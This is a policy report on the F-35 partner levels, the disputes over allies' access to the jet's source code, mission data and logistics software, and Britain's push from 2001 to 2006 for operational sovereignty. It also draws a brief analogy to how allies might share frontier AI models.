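# F-35 partner levels, the source code disputes, and what they suggest for sharing frontier AI among allies

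## The F-35 program and the software it depends on

The F-35 Lightning II is a single-seat, single-engine stealth fighter that the United States began developing with allies in the 1990s as the Joint Strike Fighter. Lockheed Martin assembles most of the aircraft in Fort Worth, Texas, and Pratt & Whitney makes the engine. The F-35A flies from ordinary runways, the F-35B can land vertically, and the F-35C operates from aircraft carriers. American forces have more than 800 F-35s and plan to buy about 1,700 more by the mid-2040s, according to *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a framework for ten more years of production. *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s* (Satam, 2026) reports that it covers at least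 850 jets for the US military plus foreign orders, at 156 aircraft a year. The framework is not yet a contract and still needs approval from Congress.

Eight allied states helped pay for the F-35's development, but none received its full source code, the human-readable text of its programs. Several spent years arguing with Washington about access to the code, the data their jets send to the United States, and what would happen if Washington cut them off.

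Governments that want to share advanced AI now face a similar choice. Anyone with a copy of an AI model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can run and modify the model. A provider can instead keep the weights on its own computers and offer *hosted access*, which lets allies send requests over a network. If one state keeps the weights of a leading model and gives its allies only hosted access, those allies may be in a weaker position than an F-35 partner, which at least has the aircraft on its own runway with working software installed.

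### Partners, customers and export rules

A Joint Program Office manages the F-35 for the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) puts the office's staff at more than 2,200 people worldwide. The Air Force and the Navy run the office together and take turns holding authority over purchases, and the program's director comes from the department that doesn't currently hold it. Congress has ordered the office to hand its work over to the services, with maintenance and supply due to move by 2027 and purchasing by 2029.

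A *partner* is a state that signed a memorandum of understanding and paid toward development. The eight partners were Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey, grouped into three levels by how much they paid. The United States removed Turkey in 2019, which leaves seven. A *customer* only buys aircraft. Japan, South Korea, Finland and Switzerland are customers. They buy through Foreign Military Sales, the standard government channel, which requires the administration to notify Congress of a sale. Congress does not review sales to partners.

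Both groups come under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR, which require government approval before anyone passes American military technology to foreigners. The rules cover technical data and services as well as hardware, so an engineer's explanation can need approval just as a spare part can. For cooperative projects between governments, the State Department can grant an umbrella approval that covers many exports. The F-35 has one, which permits companies to share things with the partners but doesn't require anyone to do so.

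### Source code, data files and the rest

People who argue about "the F-35's code" often mean different things by the phrase, and a state can hold some of those things without the others.

Engineers need a program's *source code* to understand it and change it freely. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (2018), by Lemons, Carrington and other Lockheed Martin engineers, describes a set of applications that run on top of commercial operating systems and exchange messages through controlled interfaces. The central application, the fusion module, combines what the radar, infrared cameras, radio receivers and other aircraft have picked up into a single track for each object, then passes the tracks to the pilot's display, the weapons and the jamming equipment. The design also lets Lockheed Martin produce "country-unique builds" from one American baseline. Without the source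 code, a country such as Norway can ask for its own version but can't make one itself. In 2009, Air & Space Forces Magazine, relaying a Reuters story, reported that Washington did not intend to release the code to partners or later buyers.

A squadron's jets carry *compiled software*, the machine-readable form of the same programs, which is very hard to read or alter. The squadron can fly with it, study its behavior, and restart it when it fails. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, warned in *F-35 Lightning II*, its review of fiscal 2025, that unstable mission systems may force a pilot to reset them in flight. Finding and repairing the underlying fault requires the source code.

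A recent upgrade shows how much of the jet's fighting ability depends on this installed software. When Lockheed Martin began fitting new core computers, their software performed so badly that the program wrote a cut-down version with some existing combat functions disabled. By the end of September 2025, the company had delivered 158 jets with the new computers. The airframes and engines were fine, but US forces had not received one of these jets that was ready for combat.

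A *mission data file* is a separately loaded library, which Warrior Maven's *Air Force F-35 Threat Library IDs Chinese J-20 Russian PAK 50* describes as essentially a database of known threats and friendly aircraft in particular parts of the world. Crews load it from a portable hard drive before flight, as the Australian defense minister explained in AIN's *UK Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020). *Inspiring Acquisition Excellence*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, describes mission data as the "brains" of the F-35. That overstates its role a little, since the fusion module does the processing, but the jet does depend on the data. A state that can write these files decides what its jets recognize without needing to see any source code, while a state that can't must rely on someone else's list of threats. The files are made in specialized reprogramming laboratories. Australia,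 Canada and Britain share one, and Jennings (2023) reports that they can use it to reprogram mission data quickly for sovereign missions.

The *logistics software* runs on the ground. The program is replacing the original system, ALIS (Autonomic Logistics Information System), with ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network). Squadrons use the software to plan flights, find faults, order parts, track the remaining life of engine components, and estimate the jet's current visibility to radar from logged damage and repairs. DOT&E (2024) describes servers at the squadron, country and enterprise levels, some belonging to governments and some to contractors, and reports that the squadron's applications work fully only when these levels exchange data.

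The effect of losing that connection for a long time remains uncertain. In August 2023, American testers tried F-35A flying and maintenance for about two weeks with the squadron's kit offline. DOT&E called the scope limited and wanted further tests under worse conditions. Defense-Aerospace's *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations*, a hostile account of the program, says "No network, no flight-clearance", but the test record does not support such an absolute claim.

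The *data the aircraft records* includes faults, wear on components, cockpit video for the debrief, and signals that the sensors picked up. Whoever collects the maintenance records across a whole fleet can forecast failures and stock the right parts. Those records could also reveal how often a state flies its jets, and the sensor recordings could reveal where the jets have been and what they encountered there. A state that cannot access its own records has to rely on others to tell it what condition its aircraft are in.

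Even the Pentagon's F-35 program office lacks critical technical data that the US military would need to fix the jets on its own, because the data belongs to the contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. *Data rights* are the contract terms that settle who may use and share a contractor's technical information, which includes engineering drawings and technical manuals, as GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains. When a partner is refused something, the owner may therefore well be a company rather than the US government. The share of American F-35s able to fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. GAO named access to technical data among the risks that the program office should plan for as it tries to reverse the decline.

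### A new radar, then a new missile

Suppose a hostile neighbor switches on a new air-defense radar, and a state wants its F-35s to recognize it.

Somebody first has to record the radar's signal. Analysts turn the recording into a description of the radar's transmissions, a reprogramming laboratory adds that description to the mission data file and tests the result, and crews load the new file onto the jet. In flight, antennas around the airframe pick up the radar's pulses, receivers convert them into digital reports, and a processor compares those reports with the descriptions in the file. If it finds a match, the fusion module combines the identification with what the other sensors have detected, and the pilot sees the threat's name and location. Updating the file changes neither the source code nor the compiled software on the jet.

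According to Lemons and colleagues, the file also supplies the information the system needs to schedule its scanning. It therefore affects what the receivers search for as well as how the computer identifies what they find, and a missing entry may impair both.

The work is still slow. In its fiscal 2017 report, DOT&E expected the American laboratory to need 12 to 15 months for a fully verified mission data load, which is the complete set of files. Adding one radar to an existing file should take far less time. A state without its own laboratory faces a further delay because, according to Defense-Aerospace, its raw data crosses an ocean and waits in a queue before coming back as an updated file. Some radars can't be handled by updating a data file. In 2018 the jet's warning receivers covered two frequency bands, and the designers had only reserved space for antennas to cover a third. Detecting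 a radar in that third band would require new hardware and new core software.

The same state might want its jets to carry a new missile, perhaps one made by its own industry. The aircraft's computers have to exchange data with the missile, pass it a target from the fusion module, calculate whether that target is in range, show the pilot the result, and release the weapon without damaging the jet. These functions are in the core software, so an engineer has to change the source code, compile a new version and check that nothing else has broken. A new core version can also come with new mission data, logistics software, planning tools and training simulators. DOT&E's fiscal 2020 report describes the program releasing all of these together.

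Software updates take years mainly because each change must be checked to make sure nothing else has broken. The program planned three iterations of one recent core version, 30R08, and needed at least thirteen. More than 45 months after its first test flight, 30R08 had still not reached ordinary squadrons. DOT&E noted that testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it in fiscal 2025 alone, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

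The same congestion delays weapons tests. The test plan for the previous version included 14 live events with the Small Diameter Bomb II, an American glide bomb. The F-35B test unit completed one, and the program postponed the rest to later releases. DOT&E reports that no foreign partner took part in those tests, though the test team has since included British and Australian members.

A partner's missile has to wait in this line. Several partner weapons were on the list for Block 4, the current package of upgrades. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original cost estimate and at least five years late. The program plans to reduce the package's scope, so a government waiting on one item might not get it as part of Block 4.

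The source code would solve only part of this problem. The American program has access to the code, along with test aircraft and laboratories, and still produced the record described above. A partner working alone would need its own instrumented jets, test facilities and engineers who know the code well. SLDinfo's *Software Upgradeability and the F-35 Global Enterprise* (2019) anticipated software updates as often as every few months for more than 30 years. Updates have come much more slowly, but each new common version would still arrive without the partner's changes, and its engineers would have to merge them in again or stay on an aging version. Israel avoided some of this work by adding its own system on top of the aircraft's operating system.

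Still, a state without the code cannot even start the work itself, and depends on Lockheed Martin and the program office to do it, price it and schedule it. That dependence partly extends to the radar task, because mission data and the laboratories that produce it have to be updated as the core software changes. In 2023, Jennings reported that the Pentagon had given Lockheed Martin a contract to bring the laboratory shared by Australia, Canada and Britain to full capability for Block 4.

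### Operational sovereignty

The partners wanted what they called *operational sovereignty*, the ability to operate, maintain and upgrade their aircraft without needing another state's consent each time. The best-known official use of the phrase is from 2006, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the jet, as quoted in *Joint Strike Fighter Systems*.

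The tasks those verbs describe depend on different layers. To employ the aircraft against a new radar, Britain needs mission data. To maintain it, Britain needs the logistics software, spare parts and the contractors' technical data. Upgrading it is harder, because a new missile requires new core software. The two leaders' sentence could mean that Britain must hold the source code and be able to change it, or only that Britain must have a firm promise that Lockheed Martin will do the work when asked.

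## 1995 to 2002: what partners paid and what each level bought

Britain had been a partner for ten years when Bush and Blair agreed on that wording. It got in thanks to Congress, which pressed the Pentagon to merge its new strike fighter program with a research project on jets that could land vertically. The Pentagon had run the two separately until 1995. The combined program suited the Royal Navy, which needed a successor to its vertical-landing Sea Harrier. Bolkcom's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2004) describes an agreement of December 20, 1995, under which Britain would pay $200 million and help define the aircraft's requirements and design. The money went toward a phase in which Boeing and Lockheed Martin built competing demonstrators. It covered about 10 percent of that phase's cost, according to the aviation journalists Barrie and Warwick, and the British defense ministry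 said it would decide later whether to go further.

Other allies bought much smaller stakes. The Netherlands, Norway and Denmark together committed $32 million in 1997. Canada put in $10 million in 1998 to observe how the Americans managed the program, and said it did not expect the new jet to replace its existing fighters.

Full development cost far more and needed a new agreement. Britain signed it on January 17, 2001, three days before the Clinton administration left office. The timing looked odd, since a new president might cancel the aircraft. According to the Department of Defense's transcript of the signing, *U.S., UK Defense Officials on Joint Strike Fighter Jet* (2001), Baroness Symons, the British minister who signed, said that the choice between Boeing and Lockheed Martin would begin the next month and that Washington wanted Britain to commit before letting it take part. FlightGlobal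 reported that Britain would still wait for the Bush administration to reaffirm its support before committing the money.

Britain's share was about $2 billion, or £1.3 billion. Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, shows payments from October 2001 to March 2013. Reporters at the signing asked how much influence Britain would have over the choice of contractor. Rudy de Leon, the US deputy defense secretary, said there would be no formula, only some way to make sure the people deciding heard British views. Symons added that Britain could not recover its money if the program collapsed. British staff took part in the selection, which Lockheed Martin won in October 2001.

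The 2001 agreement became a framework, and each later partner signed a supplement to it. Canada joined in February 2002. The Department of State's *Defense Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2013) and its companion volumes show Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Italy signing by the end of June, Turkey in July and Australia in October. Australia had turned down an offer in 2000. In 2002, La Franchi reported that the Australian government was struggling to fit the proposed $150 million into its budget and might settle for a lower level of participation.

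### The price of each level

GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) sets out what each state agreed to pay. Some partners contributed equipment or services as well as cash. Denmark, for instance, offered the use of an F-16 for flight tests as part of a $15 million contribution in kind. The table therefore gives both the full value of each contribution and the cash portion. The percentages are the cash portion as a share of a $33.1 billion development cost.

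| State | Level | Full value ($ million) | Cash ($ million) | Share of development cost | Staff in program office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | 2,056 | 2,056 | 6.2% | 10 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 1,028 | 3.1% | 5 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 800 | 2.4% | 3 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 175 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Australia | III | 150 | 144 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Canada | III | 150 | 100 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Norway | III | 125 | 122 | 0.4% | 1 |
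| Denmark | III | 125 | 110 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Israel | Security cooperation | about 50 | not given | not given | none |
| Singapore | Security cooperation | about 50 | not given | not given | none |

The eight partners together supplied $4.5 billion in cash, a little under 14 percent of the total. The United States paid the rest.

The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2022) puts Britain's share at about 8 percent instead of 6.2, though both figures describe the same payment. The Pentagon had originally asked Britain for 10 percent, or $2.5 billion, which implies a development phase costing about $25 billion. Britain's $2.056 billion is roughly 8 percent of that. The cost estimate then grew while Britain's contribution stayed fixed, which lowered its share to 6.2 percent. The two sources also seem to differ on the Level III states, because the Congressional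 Research Service's range of $125 million to $175 million matches the full value of their contributions, not the cash alone. It is more cautious than GAO about Israel and Singapore, reporting only that they "are believed to have contributed" $50 million each.

The partners negotiated these prices, and all of them paid less than the Pentagon wanted. Britain did not have the funds for its 10 percent, so the Pentagon accepted less in return for concessions on the disposal of project equipment and on transfers and sales to third parties. Because Britain had signed first, the Pentagon lowered its targets for everyone else. It had wanted $250 million to $500 million from each Level III state, but each paid less than $200 million.

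### What the money bought

Staff posts in the program office were probably the most useful benefit, because the people who held them could see its documents and talk to the engineers. Britain's ten staff included the deputy director of the systems engineering team, and its senior representative reported directly to the program manager. One of Italy's five was a manager on the team designing the logistics system. A Level III state had one person, who represented the government, sat on the team for command and communications systems, and sometimes lobbied for domestic companies.

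Partner staff at every level had equal access to most of the unclassified program database, but some documents were open only to Americans or to members of a particular team. Staff could ask for documents from a team they did not belong to if US rules allowed release to their country. Britain had ten people spread over several teams, so it would have needed to ask less often than Norway.

Influence over the design varied more sharply. Britain took part in the trade-offs between cost and performance and got its own military needs into the document that set the aircraft's requirements. Level III states had no direct vote on requirements, but every partner had a seat on the executive committee, which reviewed progress and resolved disputes. Partner officials also attended other senior meetings, where GAO found that they gained insight into the program and "in some cases" influence over it.

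Partners would also receive their aircraft ahead of foreign customers who bought later, with priority depending on how much they had paid toward development.

When the United States sells a weapon abroad, it can add a charge to recover part of its research and development spending. Britain, Italy and the Netherlands obtained a full waiver of that charge on their own jets, while Washington promised Level III states only that it would consider one. All eight partners could also expect a share of the levies on jets sold to nonpartners, in proportion to their contributions. The Pentagon left the final terms of the waivers and the levy shares to the production-phase agreement.

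The levels also came with different rights to use technical data. Britain could use what it received to design, build, operate and support any version of the Joint Strike Fighter, alone or with others. Italy could use the data for its defense ministry's work on the runway and vertical-landing versions. The Dutch could use it for the runway version and for their existing F-16s. A Level III state could use it only for the joint development project, so Canada, for example, had no right under this agreement to use the data later to maintain its own jets. These terms governed how a state could use information it had received, and Washington decided separately whether to release a given item.

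Israel and Singapore had a more limited arrangement outside the partnership. For their $50 million, they received progress updates, an assessment of whether the aircraft met their needs, and the chance to ask to buy it. They also received studies of how the jet might carry their own equipment. Israel later pursued this much further than any partner did.

The levels applied only to development. The Congressional Research Service notes that the later production agreement dropped them and divided shared costs according to how many aircraft each state planned to buy.

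### Contracts by competition

Governments that pay into a joint weapons program usually want *workshare*, a guarantee that their companies will receive contracts in proportion to the government's investment. Under this arrangement, governments can also expect whatever technology the work requires. But workshare sometimes forces a program to use an expensive supplier because of the supplier's location. GAO had earlier found that European production of the F-16 raised manufacturing costs, and Pentagon officials blamed workshare for delays and overruns on a missile-defense system the US Army was developing with Germany and Italy.

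The Joint Strike Fighter program awarded work on a principle the Pentagon called *best value*. Lockheed Martin would choose suppliers by competition as far as practical, and a partner's payment gave its companies a chance to bid. Nicoll (2001), a defense correspondent who covered the British signing, called it the first collaborative defense program to avoid workshare guarantees. Geoff Hoon, the British defense secretary, hoped that British firms would win around 15 percent of the work, about twice the country's share of the cost. This was plausible because Britain's largest aerospace company, BAE Systems, already belonged to both competing teams. A partner with a small aerospace industry could pay its contribution and win very little work.

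In practice, competition was more limited than the policy called for. Lockheed Martin signed agreements with some partner governments and suppliers that listed the contracts they could bid on and what those might be worth. In at least one case, it promised a foreign contractor predetermined work covering a major portion of that country's expected return. Pentagon officials told GAO that these deals were necessary to secure political support in certain countries. The officials supported using the deals but said they did not know what was in them, and hoped they would not become widespread.

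Partners accepted competition in principle, but several told GAO that political support at home depended on winning contracts worth roughly what they had paid, or more. Most had a clause allowing them to withdraw if their industry did badly. Partners soon began to complain. In January 2003 Norway signed an industrial agreement with the rival Eurofighter consortium, which many observers took as a sign of frustration, and Danish companies reportedly considered leaving. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (Bolkcom 2005) reports that by 2005 Italian and Turkish defense officials had also threatened to cut their investment.

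The Pentagon answered in June 2003 with a study estimating that partners would earn between $5 and $40 in revenue for every dollar invested. The Pentagon needed the partners to stay, and its forecasts counted revenue rather than profit. The wide range also shows that it expected competition to distribute the work unevenly.

### Permission to see the technology

Two processes separate from the partner levels determined which American technology a partner could see. Paying a contribution did not exempt any partner from either process.

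Export licensing under ITAR applied even to the technical data a foreign company needed to prepare a bid. The program used more than 400 authorizations and amendments in the demonstration phase and expected to need over 1,000 in development. Lockheed Martin's licensing staff were so busy with urgent cases that they could forecast their workload only three months ahead.

Separately, US officials had to decide whether to release classified and other sensitive military information to each foreign government under the National Disclosure Policy, which sets the procedures and criteria for such releases. Stealth technology went through an additional review. The United States had promised partners an aircraft as similar to the American one as possible within the disclosure policy, so US disclosure officials made the final decision on how similar it would be.

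The umbrella approval for cooperative exports was meant to relieve the licensing backlog. The Department of State (2002) notified Congress of it that October, but suppliers worried about liability and compliance, and nobody used it until March 2003. The first agreement under it cleared in four business days. The approval allowed American firms to share certain unclassified data with more than 200 partner suppliers. It did not cover classified information or some of the unclassified data on stealth, radar and propulsion, so companies working on the most sensitive parts of the jet still had to apply separately.

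Britain's Level I status did not exempt its companies from US limits on data transfer. FlightGlobal's *US data transfer rules are hindering the UK's JSF effort* describes an amendment to the umbrella approval that required case-by-case authorization before foreign firms, including BAE Systems, could view design requirement documents. BAE, a leading British contractor, could therefore need American permission to read documents that followed from requirements the British government had helped to write.

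One partner told GAO that some US companies avoided foreign suppliers because of the paperwork, and that some of its own firms could not get a license in time to bid. Lockheed Martin replied that it had not yet excluded any foreign supplier for this reason, but worried that it might have to. Both statements could be true, since a supplier that never bid would not appear in Lockheed Martin's account of its competitions.

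GAO also warned that pressure to keep the program on schedule could lead officials to review licenses inadequately or read their authority to release information too broadly. Some Pentagon officials confirmed that the program's goals had already influenced technology transfer decisions. GAO wanted Lockheed Martin to identify sensitive contracts in advance and consider American suppliers for them. The Pentagon accepted the recommendation but objected that using American suppliers could raise costs.

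The partners committed their money before they knew exactly which aircraft Washington would let them have. In February 2002 the program office asked Lockheed Martin to work out how closely the partners' version could match the American one. The company missed its March 2003 deadline and postponed its findings to August, by which time all eight partners had signed.

### What each side expected

The partners' cash helped Washington, but their orders mattered more. They paid about 14 percent of development costs and expected to buy 722 aircraft, nearly 23 percent of planned production. The Pentagon hoped to sell another 1,500 to 3,000 to other countries. Pete Aldridge, its acquisition chief, told reporters he anticipated foreign purchases "in the thousands" (Kozaryn 2002, *Joint Strike Fighter Attracts More Partners*). Allies flying the same jet would also find it easier to fight alongside American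 forces. Analysts cited by Bolkcom pointed out that foreign participation made the program much harder for Congress or a new administration to cancel.

According to Bolkcom, the partners' main benefit was a strong American commitment to export the aircraft to them. They also wanted work for their industries. Turkish officials called the program a "major opportunity" for Turkish industry, and Australia's Department of Industry, Tourism and Resources told a parliamentary inquiry that industrial prospects had contributed to the decision to join.

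The partners were well protected against rising costs during development. The estimated cost of that phase had climbed from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion since 1996, and they had not had to pay any of the increase. Washington could not raise a partner's contribution without that partner's consent. But if a partner refused to share legitimate costs, Washington could take that into account when negotiating the next phase, by reducing the partner's share of levies, denying a Level III state its waiver or, at worst, excluding the partner.

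Partners had much less protection against American decisions about the aircraft itself. The Pentagon usually responds to overruns by stretching the schedule, buying fewer aircraft or cutting capabilities, and any of these could hurt an ally that had no say in the decision. Britain was building an aircraft carrier, due in 2012, around a jet whose delivery date it did not control. Every partner would also have to pay more if the price per aircraft rose. A partner that wanted its own weapon on the jet would have to pay to integrate it, unless the others agreed to adopt it as standard.

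### Whether anyone promised source code

Britain has the best claim to such a promise. The claim rests on letters that Hoon exchanged with William Cohen, the outgoing US defense secretary, when the two governments signed their agreement in January 2001. The agreement covered only the development phase, so the letters set out principles for the aircraft's whole life. Hoon and Cohen called "appropriate sharing of technical information to meet UK national needs" a fundamental principle. Nicoll thought the wording vague, but reported that officials and industry executives understood it to include stealth technology, "software codes" and the ability to integrate British weapons, so that Britain could operate the aircraft independently.

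Hoon's own statements were more careful. When a member of Parliament asked in February whether British suppliers would have full access to stealth and other technologies, Hoon replied that the documents provided for "extensive access to technical information", according to Hansard (2001). In November he went further and said that the letters allowed for a national support capability, including a British *design authority* "if required". A design authority is responsible for an aircraft's design and approves changes to it, so it would have a strong case for seeing source code, but Hansard (2001) records no mention of software in his answer.

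Britain's spending plans suggest a more modest arrangement. It had set aside £600 million for national requirements outside the joint program. In April 2001, Hoon explained in Hansard (2001) that part of this would pay for British weapons and their delivery to the American prime contractor for testing, so that the contractor could design their integration. Britain could get its weapons onto the jet without access to the source code, as long as the contractor did the work.

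There is even less evidence about the other partners. GAO's level-by-level summary of the agreements does not list source code as a benefit for any partner. Several partners had exchanged letters with Washington about supporting the aircraft at home, but in 2003 they told GAO that they still needed access to technical data before they could plan that support.

One of the documents signed in January 2001 was marked secret, and Symons would say only that it covered security issues, so the public record does not rule out a private assurance. It indicates only that Britain received a written commitment to "appropriate" sharing, which British officials took to include software, and that US disclosure officials remained free to decide what was appropriate.

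## 2001 to 2006: Britain demands access to the software

British ministers spent the next five years seeking a firmer commitment than a promise of "appropriate" sharing. Britain did not expect its first F-35 until about 2014, so it had no immediate use for the software. Its deadline was December 2006, when the partners planned to sign a second memorandum of understanding, because Britain would have much less to bargain with after signing. The memorandum would cover production, maintenance and later development.

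The House of Commons Defence Committee, which scrutinizes the defence ministry, wanted the matter settled before then. In a 2005 report quoted in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young, Ito and colleagues, 2010), the committee asked for "sovereign capability", meaning the ability to maintain and upgrade the jet independently. It doubted that Britain should stay in the program without this. According to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program*, the government replied that an exchange of letters between the two defence secretaries already recognized the need. The government presumably meant the letters of January 2001, whose vagueness was why the committee was worried.

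### Why Britain wanted so much access

The ministry worried most about wartime changes to the aircraft. British forces use a procedure called an *urgent operational requirement* to add equipment to an aircraft quickly when they find during a campaign that they need it. They had used it to upgrade the Harrier II, an older vertical-landing jet, more than 40 times. Tom Burbage, the Lockheed Martin executive in charge of F-35 program integration, told Warwick that all but a handful of those changes had helped the Harrier work with American forces, which the F-35 would do by design. That answer is reasonable for a war fought alongside the United States, but weaker for a war like the Falklands in 1982, which Britain fought without American forces, or for a threat that seems urgent to Britain but not to the United States.

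Britain had also bought design authority for the Harrier II, and in 2001 Hoon had kept open the option of doing the same for the F-35. But Burbage said Britain did not plan to do so. By mid-2006, at least on Lockheed Martin's account, Britain had therefore given up the role that would have been its strongest argument for seeing the code.

Britain also wanted access because of its weapons. The government told the Defence Committee that British and American vertical-landing jets would share a common baseline but carry different weapons. Adding each British weapon would therefore require a change to the core software, and Britain wanted assurance that it would get these changes when it asked.

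British officials also had to certify the aircraft as safe to fly. They could test the compiled software, but testing alone would not show why it behaved as it did. To learn that, they would need to read parts of the code or see the contractor's safety evidence. Neither would require the right to change the code, so certification supported a narrower request than upgrades did.

British requests for American approval of almost anything linked to American technology could take 20 days or more, according to The Washington Times (2006), and British officers thought such delays would severely restrict F-35 operations. The Ministry of Defence had already complained in its 2005 Defence Industrial Strategy that American disclosure rules were less suited to joint programs than European rules. It insisted that it only wanted to be able to adapt what it bought, not to gain a commercial advantage for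 British companies.

### The attempt to escape ITAR licensing

Britain first tried to remove the licensing requirement for a large class of exports, including those for the F-35. In May 2000 the Clinton administration launched an initiative to speed up arms exports to allies. One of Britain's main aims under the initiative was an exemption from ITAR for certain equipment and services, according to the UK Parliament Defence Committee's *Background to the Treaty*. Only Canada had such an exemption at the time.

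Section 38(j) of the US Arms Export Control Act allowed a licensing exemption only for a country whose export controls conformed to the American system, and British and Australian controls did not (Mondaq, 2004). The two allies agreed to meet some of the requirements but not all of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Licensing Exemptions, Round Two*. British and American officials settled on proposed texts by May 2003, and the Bush administration asked Congress to waive the remaining conditions.

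The Senate was willing to approve the exemptions, but the House of Representatives was not. The main opponent was Henry Hyde, chairman of the House International Relations Committee and a Republican like the president. His committee published a report against the exemptions, *U.S. Weapons Technology at Risk* (2004), whose appendices include nine months of letters between Hyde and the State Department. Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, co-signed the last one. OODA Loop reported in 2004 that the committee feared weapons might end up with terrorist groups. According to a press report reposted by Battle Updates, Hyde also objected that Britain would not strengthen its laws on passing military technology to third countries. These objections were mostly about where American technology might go after it reached Britain.

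Hoon lobbied for the exemption and wrote to the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, in June 2004. He told Parliament that he looked forward to a "successful conclusion" (Hansard, 2004). The Senate put the exemption into that year's defense authorization bill. According to an indignant opinion column in The Washington Times (2005), Hyde and Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had it removed when the two chambers reconciled their versions. Congress instead gave British and Australian license applications faster handling. In November 2005 the Defence Committee expressed concern about a Financial Times report that the administration considered the opposition insurmountable (DefenceTalk, *ITAR Waiver Defence Committee Comment*, 2005).

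The exemption would have done less for the F-35 than the long fight over it suggests. A British minister told Parliament that it would cover "certain unclassified defence items and technical data" (Hansard, 2003), so Britain would probably still have needed separate permission for the jet's most sensitive software. Washington also rarely refused licenses. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that it approved 99.8 percent of those for trade between the two countries, so for most goods Britain's problem was delay and uncertainty.

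This may explain why people in Washington blamed different institutions. In March 2006 a Republican congressional source told The Washington Times that the Pentagon, not Congress, was the problem. The House had blocked the exemption, but defense officials had a large say in whether to release the F-35's classified technology, and they could have acted without a new law.

Bush and Blair tried another route in June 2007 by signing a treaty on defence trade. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate but no vote in the House, where the opposition had been strongest. The Senate had still not approved it in early 2010. Britain and Australia received an exemption in 2024 under AUKUS, their security pact with the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul on Admin's Long Overdue Certification of ITAR Exemptions* presents it as the result of pressure from the House.

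### March 2006: two allies threaten not to sign

Once the exemption seemed dead, Britain turned to the one document that Washington needed it to sign. Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, had said in November 2005 that "there has to be a plan B". According to Defense Industry Daily's *ITAR Fallout*, officials told The Sunday Times that Britain was considering leaving the program. In January 2006 the French defence minister, Michèle Alliot-Marie, made an unexpected verbal offer to sell Britain up to 150 Rafale carrier fighters.

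Drayson testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee in Washington in March. The hearing was about the Pentagon's plan to cancel an alternative engine for the F-35 that Rolls-Royce was developing with General Electric. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Britain Pushes for Second JSF Engine*, Drayson told the senators that Britain was "determined to make a success of JSF".

According to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*, Drayson then said he would "not be able to sign the MoU" unless Britain had enough information and technology to decide for itself whether the aircraft was "fit to fight". He called operational sovereignty a matter of "paramount importance" and defined it as the ability to "integrate, upgrade, operate and sustain" the jet "as we see fit and without recourse to others".

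The press coverage mentions source code, but the passages it quotes from this testimony do not. The Washington Times reported that Britain would cancel a $21 billion order unless it got "full access" to the jet's critical computer codes, but Britain had not ordered any aircraft. AFP's *Bush, Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) refers to "access codes", which suggests a password rather than source code.

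The reporters had some basis for describing a demand for source code, because Drayson's wording implied one. A state needs the source code to upgrade the jet "without recourse to others", but not to have upgrades done promptly when it asks.

Australia made a similar threat on the same day but asked for less. Rear Admiral Raydon Gates, head of the Australian defence staff in Washington, told the senators that Australia would need "guaranteed access to necessary data and technology" to "operate and support" its jets before it could join the next phase. That sentence does not mention upgrades or independence from others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Would It Reduce Cost?* reports that Gates also testified that Australia's highest priority was to keep the program's cost, schedule and capability on target. Australia, unlike Britain, was willing to see the second engine cancelled if that helped.

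After the hearing, Drayson asked for a written assurance by June. Kenneth Krieg, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, testified the next day that the government planned to respond by then. Burbage called the dispute more emotional than factual. He argued that technology transfer problems had not kept any partner's companies from doing their assigned work, though he admitted that licensing was "cumbersome".

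That missed the main British complaint, which was about aircraft in service a decade later. Burbage addressed that complaint when he explained that "the USA does not release things that far in advance". GAO likewise reported in March 2006 that officials had decided whether to release classified technology to partners as questions arose during development. Britain wanted a commitment before it signed, but the American system was designed for item-by-item decisions.

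### The May statement and the July principles

Bush and Blair announced their agreement on May 26. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Bush and Prime Minister Blair* (2006) has three sentences on the F-35. The leaders agreed that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the jet "such that the UK retains operational sovereignty over the aircraft". They also agreed to protect the program's sensitive technologies, and said they were still working out the details.

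The leaders kept Drayson's term but left out "without recourse to others", the part that would have required source code. American officials told AFP that Britain would be able to make its own adaptations without calling in US technicians. That goes further than the text, but the officials did not explain what kind of adaptations they meant. They could have meant either new mission data files or changes to the core software.

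The British ministry told Warwick that there was "still some way to go" and that negotiators were discussing eight key points. Burbage said Lockheed Martin would still have to apply for an export license each time it transferred American technology that Britain needed to keep its jets in service. Flight International inferred that an agreement between the governments would guarantee that Washington would grant those licenses, but the statement contains no such guarantee.

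Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*, summarizing the trade publication Inside Defense, reports that Krieg and Sir Peter Spencer, the British procurement chief, signed a joint statement of principles in July on how Britain would achieve operational sovereignty. It adds that the two sides would write classified annexes by November, with procedures and understandings for specific technologies. The annexes would matter more to Britain than another statement of principle because they would determine what it could get.

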